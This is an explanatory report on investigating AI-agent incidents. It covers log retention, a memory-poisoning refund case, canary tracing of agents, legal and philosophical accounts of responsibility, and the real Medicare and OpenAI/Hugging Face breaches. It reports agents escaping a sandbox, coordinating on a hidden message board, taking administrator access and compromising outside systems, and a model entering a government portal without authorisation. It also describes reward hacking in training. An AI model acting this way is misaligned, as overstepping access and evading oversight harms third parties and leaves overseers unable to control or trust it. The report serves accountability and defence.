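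Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set different rules. A company without these duties may well choose six months because that is the Act's minimum.

For an agent with memory, that can be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six months may expire before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted gradually. The retailer can work out its own minimum:

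T(keep) ≥ T(memory) + T(discovery)

The agent's notes last for 90 days. Suppose the agent uses a forged note on the note's last day, and the customer takes another 120 days to complain about a missing refund. The log of the run that saved the note would then be 210 days old when the investigation began. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost that log about a month earlier. If the agent copies an old note into a new one, the copy lasts another 90 days, so the retailer should keep the original log entry for as long as any copy remains.

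Longer retention conflicts with data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs. A refund agent's prompts contain emails, bank details and perhaps facts about customers unconnected to the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues want as much of the model's input as possible kept in tamper-proof storage for investigators, because manipulated text may exist only briefly. They acknowledge that nobody has yet examined in depth how to balance this against data protection. *Auditable Agents* lists selective recording, redaction and restricted access as possible remedies, but doesn't establish which would preserve enough evidence.

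The retailer can resolve part of the conflict by storing the content separately from the proof. The signed log could contain a hash of each email, while the email itself sits in another store with a shorter retention period. After the retailer deletes the email, the log still verifies, and if someone later produces a copy, the hash shows whether the text is the same. But if no copy survives, nobody can find out what the email said. Hashing alone doesn't protect bank details, because someone could compute the hash of every plausible account number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each number before hashing it prevents this.

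Once an investigation begins, the retailer should suspend scheduled deletion of records from the runs under investigation. Otherwise, a deletion schedule that sensibly protects privacy may erase the evidence before people agree on who should collect it.

Deciding what records to keep is separate from deciding what to disclose. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that extensive logs can contain sensitive information that is neither necessary nor desirable in a report. The retailer's investigators need the forged email. The bank that received the money needs the stranger's account number, and the customer needs to know when the refund will arrive, but neither needs a complete prompt.

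Publishing only totals still leaves some risk. If one company had filed nine of the ten reports in a category, it could subtract its own figures and learn about the incident in the tenth. Restricting disclosure also doesn't replace deletion, because anything the retailer keeps may leak.

### The completed record

The table below completes the record for the refund case. It assumes that software outside the agent signed every tool call and result, including memory reads and writes, as it happened, and that the other records were ordinary files. It also assumes that the alert read only "Refund agent: unusual activity" and that the supervisor would have needed four minutes to find the stop control.

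| Question | Finding | Evidence | Reliability and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the action? | The saved note led the agent to the wrong account. Without it, wrong payments fell from 60 to 2 in 100 replays. Instalments and a rule that checked each payment separately let the money leave without approval. A daily limit of €1,000 would have cut the loss to €960. | Signed log of the forged email, the note and the ten payments; replay counts | The log is protected from the time of each call. The replays may have used a later model version. |
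| Under whose authority did the agent act? | Nobody authorised these payments. The head of support had delegated a refund of €4,800 to the customer's own account. The credential allowed payments to any account. | The refund request, the customer's file and the credential settings | These are unsigned files. The retailer should check backups to confirm which account was on file that day. |
| Who decided the operating conditions? | The platform engineer and the head of support let the agent save facts from any email. The head of support and the risk reviewer suspended the daily check on payments, and nobody restored it. The finance systems owner left the credential without a limit. The platform engineer chose the newest model. | Configuration snapshots, change records, and a new entry, dated to the investigation, for the missing credential record | It is unknown whether anyone considered a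 credential limit, or what warnings about memory attacks the engineer had received. |
| Who could have interrupted the action? | An automatic pause at minute 7 would have saved €2,880. The supervisor could have saved at most €960, and only by stopping the agent without first checking the account. | Alert log, a copy of the alert, duty rules and a timed test of the stop control | The test took place after the loss. It is unclear whether the duty rules expected anyone to stop the agent on so vague an alert. |

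## When the evidence is split between organisations

The completed record of the refund case comes almost entirely from the retailer's own systems, because the retailer both ran the agent and lost the money. When an agent harms an outsider, several organisations hold pieces of the evidence, and they may not know about each other.

Suppose the retailer also runs an agent that checks competitors' prices, and a faulty retry setting makes it send millions of requests an hour to a small shop's website.

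| Organisation | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The shop (affected service) | The requests, their times, and the network addresses or logins behind them | Which model chose the requests, and who runs the agent |
| The model provider | The text sent to the model, the replies, the session and the paying account | What the agent did with the replies |
| The retailer (deployer) | The agent's tools, memory and settings | The damage at the shop, and any change the provider made to the model |

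The shop knows about the overload but can't find the retailer. The provider has the retailer's account on file but no reason to look at it, and the retailer may not know that anything went wrong. Investigators can join these records through platform logs, payment trails and court orders, but *Who Owns This Agent?* argues that this takes too long to repeat for every incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, connected their findings about the July 2026 intrusion only after each had begun its own investigation.

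### Tracing an agent with a planted signal

The paper proposes a protocol for linking what the shop sees to what the model provider sees. An authorised party, such as the police or a hosting company's abuse team, places a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. The agent passes that text to its model, so the signal appears in the provider's logs beside an account number. For the shop, the steps would be:

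1. The shop reports the overload to its hosting company. The abuse team sees that the agent keeps returning to the same price pages, and adds a lamp that doesn't exist, with the code "QX-7T41-LM", to one of them.
2. The team records when the agent loads the page, say 14:03:10, and allows a minute on either side for queues and inaccurate clocks.
3. It sends the code and the two-minute window to every participating model provider, because it doesn't know which one the agent uses.
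4. Each provider searches the model inputs from that window. One of them finds the code in a session under the retailer's account.
5. That provider reviews the match. It can warn the retailer, slow the agent down or suspend the account, or pass the result to the abuse team for further investigation.

If an agent accepts messages or calls, the authorised party can start a conversation with it. Otherwise, the party has to predict where the agent will go next. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal, so the search finds nothing.

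The two-minute window keeps the search manageable, because the work depends on how many sessions were active then, not on the size of the provider's archive.

The lamp code is an exact-text signal, which the paper calls a lexical canary. A provider can find it with a text search, and it is very unlikely to match by accident. But ordinary processing can destroy it. For example, speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, or the agent's software may drop it when summarising a page before the model receives it.

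The other type, a semantic canary, is a signal carried by meaning, style or structure. On a phone call, it might be the caller's mood combined with the way they frame the conversation. Many sessions will contain an angry caller, so the authorised party plants several signals at once, drawn at random from a longer list. The provider then uses a trained classifier to look for the combination. A session matches if

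|F ∩ K| ≥ m

where K is the set of planted signals, F is the set of signals the classifier finds in the session, and m is the number needed for a match.

### Detection and error rates

The researchers tested the protocol on synthetic conversations, on web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, and on an agent attempting fifteen hacking exercises they had built. The search found every exact-text code planted in the conversations and the exercises. On web pages, the result depended on whether the code survived processing. When a language model extracted each page's content first, codes survived more than 60% of the time, but the paper shows this only for the top eight of 30.

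Signals carried by meaning were less precise. In the table, a marked input is one that contains planted signals. The last column is a calculation that assumes 10,000 unrelated sessions were active in the window.

| Setting | Signals planted | Needed for a match | Marked inputs found | Unmarked inputs matched | Wrong matches in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
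| Conversations, stricter | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages, stricter | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Hacking exercises | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Hacking exercises, stricter | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 180 |

At a false-match rate of 1.5%, the right session would appear among 150 wrong ones. The stricter setting for conversations reduces the wrong matches to 20 but misses about one marked conversation in five. A match of this kind is a lead, so the paper describes the output as a ranked list of candidates for review.

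A second round with fresh signals would narrow the list. If errors in the two rounds were independent, the stricter conversation setting would leave an average of 0.04 wrong matches among 10,000 sessions, but the right session would pass both rounds only 62% of the time. That assumption is optimistic, because some sessions probably naturally resemble many of the signals.

The detection rates may also be too high. Marked web pages and exercises were longer than unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text, and the researchers did not control for this. The false-match rate for the exercises comes from only 150 sessions. The researchers describe the search as practical for large providers, but they tested the speed of the exact-text search on at most 13,000 documents, and no provider ran it on real logs.

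The researchers also tested operators who knew the list of possible signals and tried to defeat the search. With five signals planted, detection fell to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for the exercises and 19.2% for conversations. In a separate test with nine signals, detection for conversations was 84.7%. In one series of exercises, resisting the search reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. The protocol should therefore work well on a careless operator like the retailer, but it is much less dependable against someone running a chat scam.

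### What the protocol depends on

If an agent's model runs on its operator's own computers, there is no provider log to search. If a provider runs the model, a search can work only if the provider keeps model inputs, records which account each session belongs to, and answers requests honestly. A search that finds nothing proves little if some providers did not take part.

The agent must also still be active when someone plants the signal. The refund agent finished its payments in eighteen minutes, probably before anyone could have planted one. The paper's definition of an exact-text signal partly solves this problem, because it includes any long string that was unique within the window. A website that puts a new reference number on every page it serves, and logs each one, could ask the model provider to search for those numbers weeks later, if the provider still had its logs.

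The search runs inside the provider, so the requesting party sees no unrelated sessions. But the provider still scans the sessions of everyone active at the time, and a false match can cast suspicion on an innocent customer. People could also misuse the protocol, for example to unmask a journalist whose agent was lawfully reading public pages. The paper would therefore limit requests to authorised parties, log them for audit and have someone review each match before anyone acts on it. It also requires providers to keep requests secret from the operator. Secrecy makes sense during an investigation, but the audit becomes more important because a wrongly matched customer might never learn of the mistake.

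### Identifiers that agents carry or pass on

An agent could instead identify itself openly. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance of a system its own identifier, because a user account doesn't separate the activity of two agents that share it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier would let a service act against one harmful agent. It contrasts identifiers with OAuth tokens, which can't link an agent's activity across services or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. But an operator might not use an identifier, and a thief can use someone else's. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by an international group of experts, said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

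A request identifier is a number that the first system attaches to a request and every later system copies into its own log. If the retailer attached its run number to each €480 payment and the payment provider stored it, the two companies could match their records exactly. This takes little effort, but it works only between organisations that have agreed to copy the number, and the shop has no such agreement with the retailer.

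| Method | Session | Account | Organisation | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | Yes, as a candidate | Yes | Only if the provider checked who holds the account | No |
| Identifier the agent carries | Yes, if each instance has its own | Only if the issuer recorded one | Only if the issuer checked it | No |
| Request identifier | Yes, if every system copied it | Through the first system's records | Usually the one that started the request | No, but it can lead to the run's configuration |

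None of these methods finds the person who set the agent's operating conditions. *Who Owns This Agent?* defines the operator as the party that builds and deploys the agent and holds the account, but different people can fill these roles. The retailer's account may be in the platform engineer's name even though a contractor chose the retry setting. A software supplier may hold one account for fifty customers, or someone may have stolen the account's key. The account holder is the right person to ask first, but identifying who made the decision then depends on the retailer's change records.

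### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into a non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs the portal. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, but did not access individual patients' records. OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it had not authorised this access, and apologised.

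Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
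| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Services Australia had the server, and OpenAI had the records of the task and the model's steps. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The warning took 83 days, even though this case involved one organisation fewer than the shop's because OpenAI was both model provider and deployer.

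The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated statistics. But because of the delay, the agency apparently spent almost three months unaware of a flaw that let outsiders run commands on its server. Any organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would also have had no logs left from June to compare with OpenAI's account.

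OpenAI waited from mid-August to notify the government because it wanted to give a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). That aim is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But the company's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. If the later statement is right, the agency needed to replace those credentials, and the first notice gave it no reason to. Kwon told the hearing that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

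OpenAI sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the use of a generic inbox as the only channel. In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White reports Kwon's explanation that staff saw a technical problem and wanted to reach technical counterparts. OpenAI could have phoned someone, but the agency also took about 36 hours to notice a message in an inbox meant for such warnings.

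Other Australian cases from the same review show why one organisation's evidence is not enough. OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. OpenAI could describe what its agents had done, but the agency's policies determined whether that information should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents used third-party browsing and download services, so the institute's logs may well identify those services and not OpenAI. OpenAI decided that this activity "seemed consistent with public access" and did not meet its criterion for disclosure, but the institute was better placed to judge that.

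Searching old records without a narrow time window is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. By early October, it had notified over 100 organisations.

### Evidence terms in supplier contracts

The retailer can avoid some of these problems by agreeing terms with its model provider and payment provider before anything goes wrong.

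The model provider would have to keep inputs, outputs, times, session numbers and account numbers for at least 210 days, the period for which the retailer needs its own logs. If it won't store customers' text for that long, it could keep a hash of each input and output, which would at least let the retailer prove that its own copy is genuine. Both suppliers should also suspend deletion as soon as either side reports an incident.

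Each supplier should store the retailer's run number with every call and return it on request. The contract should also specify one time zone for all logs. White dates the Medicare breach to 18 June and Information Age dates it to 19 June, presumably because of the time difference. An investigator who searched a two-minute window on the wrong day would find nothing.

A notice period should begin when the supplier first has reason to suspect an incident, not when it finishes investigating. If OpenAI had been required to warn Services Australia within 24 hours of 12 August, the warning would have arrived four weeks earlier. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff. The first notice should separate what the supplier has ruled out from what it hasn't yet checked,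 and the supplier should state any later corrections explicitly.

The contract should also name a contact at each provider who can stop the agent at any hour. The payment provider's contact must be able to freeze a credential, and the model provider's must be able to end a session or suspend the account. An inbox that staff check once a day is too slow for an agent that can send ten payments in eighteen minutes. Each contact needs a way to verify callers, or anyone could halt the retailer's refunds with a phone call. A yearly drill would show whether the arrangement works.

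A small retailer may be unable to negotiate any of this with a large model provider, but it can compare retention periods before choosing one and save whatever identifiers the provider returns with each response. The shop has no contract with either the retailer or the model provider, so it has to rely on a tracing protocol or a legal duty to report. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry it would welcome.

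## What attribution settles about responsibility

With good records and cooperative suppliers, the retailer can find out what caused the ten payments and who set up the agent that made them. It may still not know whether to discipline the risk reviewer or who should bear the loss. After an incident, people often confuse five claims about a person, although each can be true without the next being true.

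| Claim | What makes it true | Example in which the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| They contributed causally | Something they did made a difference to the harm | The customer's request for a refund started the run, but the customer chose none of the agent's settings |
| They authorised the conditions | They fixed an operating condition, or left it in place when it was their job to consider it | The risk reviewer suspended the daily check, but was on a plane during the payments |
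| They could have interrupted | They had the information, understanding, authority, means and time | A supervisor with a clear alert and a working stop button used those minutes to stop a €50,000 fraud instead |
| They are to blame | They fell short of what others could reasonably expect, without a good excuse | An engineer ignored a plain warning, but the bank returned all the money, so nobody has a loss to claim for |
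| They are legally liable | A legal rule makes them pay or punishes them | None follows, but liability can exist without blame: paying a stranger doesn't cancel the retailer's debt to the customer |

The retailer's records bear directly on the first three claims. Blame also depends on a standard of conduct, and liability depends on a legal rule, but a trace contains neither. An investigator who writes "responsible" in a report should therefore say which claim they mean.

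### Actions that nobody could predict

Some philosophers think that nobody is to blame for certain actions of learning machines. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The argument runs as follows:

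1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or check everything it will do.
3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

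Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap, and thinks society can't avoid them by giving up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

The weak step is from 2 to 3, because people can control a machine without predicting what it will do. The finance systems owner could have capped the day's payments at €1,000, even though nobody at the retailer could have predicted the stranger's account number. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers, but treats this as "a different point". In the refund case it is the main point, because the people involved have to answer for running an agent on those terms, whether or not they could foresee each payment.

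Statistics can help decide who is responsible, even though they can't rule out errors. If the retailer knows that its agent pays a wrong account once in 1,000 refunds, it can accept that rate, set money aside or add a check, and other people can fairly ask it to defend the choice. Matthias dismisses statistics because, even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that doesn't guarantee against errors, but holding someone responsible doesn't require such a guarantee.

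The refund agent also differs from the lift in how it learned. Matthias contrasts programs that store explicit facts, which people can read and correct, with neural networks, whose knowledge people can only infer from behaviour. The agent's model is a neural network, but what changed in use was a note in its memory. Anyone with access could have read or deleted that note at any time in the three weeks before the payments. They couldn't have worked out how the model would treat the note by inspecting the model, but they could have tested it.

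The argument does seem right about a narrower set of cases, where nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm and no reasonable limit would have prevented it. But even there it supports only a conclusion about blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but some forms of legal responsibility require much less control than blame does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, requires only relatively simple causal control. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

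### Too many contributors

The retailer has the opposite difficulty as well, because several people had some control. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Applied to the refund case, the worry can be put as an argument:

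1. The loss resulted from the contributions of several people.
2. None of those contributions was enough to produce it alone.
3. A person's responsibility is a share of the total, and the share shrinks as more people contribute.
4. Each person therefore has only a small share, perhaps too small to justify blame.

Premise 3 is false. The savings from the full approval rule (€4,320) and from a €1,000 daily limit (€3,840) add up to €8,160, which is more than the €4,800 lost, so they can't be shares of a total, just as the effects in the replays can't. Adding a sixth careless colleague would not reduce either figure.

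Thompson's own answer is to judge each official personally, by whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome (the causal test) and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional test). Each test has matching excuses, and each of the five people at the retailer has at least one to offer.

| Person | Best defence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Head of support | Customers kept having to repeat their details, and refunds were stuck during a sale | Never asked for the daily check back |
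| Platform engineer | Considered privacy, and may have had no warning about forged emails | Any warning the engineer did receive |
| Finance systems owner | The payment provider issues credentials without a limit | Past refund totals would have suggested one |
| Risk reviewer | Approved an exception for only two weeks | It was still running four months later |
| Duty supervisor | The alert was vague and the stop control was hard to find | Took four minutes to open the alert |

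Each choice was defensible when the person made it. The head of support may have expected the risk reviewer to restore the check when the exception expired, and the risk reviewer may have expected the head of support to ask. This is how responsibility gets lost among many hands. But the expiry date was in a change record with both their names on it, so ignorance is a poor excuse and some criticism of both seems fair. The case against the supervisor is much weaker, since they could have saved at most €960, and blaming them would put them in the moral crumple zone.

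### Someone who understands the whole system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for more than a list of names. Their starting point is a drunk driver who is too impaired to control the car at the moment of the crash. The driver is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving. They extend this idea to systems with many people and machines:

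1. A person is responsible for an action only if the process behind it is their own, which requires them to understand it and to accept that others may hold them to account.
2. An autonomous system can be part of the process through which people act.
3. For such a system, at least one person involved in its design or use must therefore be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do, and that others may legitimately react to them because of its effects and their own role.
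4. If no single person meets both parts, the system is not under meaningful human control.

This is the tracing condition. A separate "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. In one example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Both groups have a role, but no one meets the tracing condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude there is arguably a responsibility gap.

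The retailer's case looks similar. The platform engineer understood the agent's memory but regarded payments as someone else's concern. The head of support was accountable for refunds but may not have known that an email could change who received them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition can still apply when no single person can understand a system built from several companies' products. They accept that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and they require only that someone be "in the position to understand". However, a company can easily meet that requirement on paper. The retailer could send the head of support on a half-day course, declare the condition met, and blame that person the next time something goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence that people are able and motivated to do their part in practice. A reasonable test would be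 to ask the head of support, before launch, what could make the agent pay the wrong person.

A record of decisions can show that an apparent gap in responsibility isn't real. Here, the change records show that two people suspended the daily check, so "the agent did it" is an incomplete account. But if nobody understood at the time how memory affected payments, the record can only show where the gap was. To close it, the retailer has to make somebody responsible for how memory affects payments before the agent runs again. A second loss from a forged note would be much harder to excuse than the first, because people would know about the risk from the inquiry.

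### Who should bear the loss

Blaming individuals would do little for the retailer, because dismissing the risk reviewer would not recover the €4,800 or put a limit on the credential. Tracing the decisions back as far as the stopping rule allows identifies people who could have chosen differently, but their choices may have been reasonable even if they turned out badly.

Another option is to hold the group responsible. Thompson argues that the two usual answers, holding the person at the top responsible or holding everyone collectively responsible, both distort the idea of responsibility. Here, they would mean blaming a chief executive who had never heard of the credential, or treating the supervisor and the risk reviewer alike. But collective responsibility does fit one failure. Nobody had the job of reviewing memory and payments together, which was a fault in how the retailer organised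 its work.

The retailer could also accept strict responsibility, which means covering the customer's loss whether or not anyone there was at fault. It chose the agent's limits, benefits from the agent's work, and can insure itself. The customer would then get the money without waiting for 100 replays. Matthias describes a similar arrangement for accidents that are nobody's fault, in which society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

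The objection is that a deployer may be paying for somebody else's mistake. According to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The report recommends that responsibility for preventing harm sit with whoever is best able to prevent it. In the refund case that was the retailer, which could have asked for a daily limit without the model provider's help. If an unannounced model update had caused the payments, it would have been the provider. A sensible arrangement is for the retailer to pay the customer at once and then use the evidence to decide whether to claim against a supplier. Detailed attribution matters much more for that decision than for the payment to the customer.

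### What the law requires

Courts can often decide who is liable without knowing which component failed. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days and did not get the refund.

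In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

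The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The error might have come from a model, an old document or a badly written rule, but the tribunal didn't need to know which to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

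Air Canada lost on two points because it did not produce evidence that it should have had. It relied on contract terms without producing them, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal therefore assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline (an adverse inference) and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight.

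The decision is a weak guide to harder cases. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The case also concerned wrong information, whereas an agent can cause a loss directly.

California has put a similar idea into law in section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*, 2025). Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

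The section therefore removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. Claimants still need a legal basis, such as the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care (summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*). A developer can't argue that nobody is liable because the machine acted alone, but can still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, which would be a version of Matthias's argument.

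The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product without any proof of fault. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but two rules make this easier:

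- If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

A manufacturer may therefore be unable to rebut a presumption because its logs are poor. The directive would not cover the €4,800, because it compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, with exceptions for professional use. It could compensate someone whose personal assistant agent deleted their family photographs.

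Australia's parliamentary Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made more than 40 recommendations in its final report in November 2026, including one to create an AI safety regulator. None is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. A rapid review published the same month raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by proving it had adequate procedures. If an AI offence followed that model, change records and drill results would be the obvious evidence of those procedures.

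### Whether naming people makes them hide mistakes

Detailed attribution depends on staff writing things down, and they may stop if the records are used in disciplinary hearings. The most useful words in the retailer's change records are "a refund could be split". A risk reviewer who expects to be punished for that line will leave it out next time, and a supervisor may invent a reason for a four-minute delay. The retailer's more detailed forms would then contain less accurate information.

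Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades, mainly by separating learning from punishment. Under the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report certain safety events within 72 hours, forbids employers from penalising them based on what they report, and restricts who can see their personal details. This approach, known as just culture, does not protect staff who commit wilful misconduct or show a manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk.

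There is some evidence that people report more of their own errors when the law protects them for doing so. After Denmark passed such a law for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose sharply. An organisation has to know about errors to fix them, though the rise in reports doesn't prove that flying became safer.

The retailer could copy much of this. Its incident file could refer to "the risk reviewer" and leave the name in the personnel system, since the role is enough to find out why the exception stayed in place after the sale ended. It could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest report, except in cases of deliberate or reckless acts. It could also have people other than the investigators handle discipline, using evidence they gather themselves.

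A company can't offer protection from the courts. The EU regulation has the force of law, whereas a company's promise binds only the company, and a judge may order it to hand over the candid file it asked staff to write. Staff who take their concerns to a regulator may also have little protection. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), another UK parliamentary report, lists protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in AI regulation, alongside liability and redress. Fixing liability and redress without protecting whistleblowers would give companies more reason to keep records, but it would also make their employees more reluctant to speak up.

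## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, traced part by part

In the invented refund case, the retailer has every record it needs. Much of the evidence about the July 2026 incident is private, which makes it a harder test of the four questions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The agents taking the test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet, and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says it did not intend the agents to do any of this.

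Most of the public evidence comes from two documents dated 26 August 2026: a technical report from OpenAI and an independent review. For the review, Greenblatt and two researchers from METR studied the agents' transcripts on OpenAI's premises.

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally and that was connected to the internet. Most of the agents behind the attack ran an unreleased research model. Others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

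| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. More notes follow, and the service becomes a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service. |
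| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board. On-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required. |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity overloads the service. Responders find the compromise and rebuild the service, which also erases the messages. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posts them on the board. |
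| 11 July | Agents read secrets from a Hugging Face server and later run commands on it. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30, many of the agents stop at once. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part. |

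### What caused the attack

OpenAI trained the research model to keep working on hard problems and to collaborate with other agents. The company later reviewed its training runs and found that some had rewarded agents for going outside their tasks. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library broke into the environment holding the original, copied it and earned the reward. This kind of probing became more common during part of a training run that contributed to the model.

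The training also overlapped with the first message board. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates its start to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. Erasing the messages in July therefore did not remove anything the model had learned from using them, which may be why agents had a new board running within about a day of the restart.

The tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tasks, because agents also joined the board more often when they had larger reasoning budgets, and hard tasks use more of the budget.

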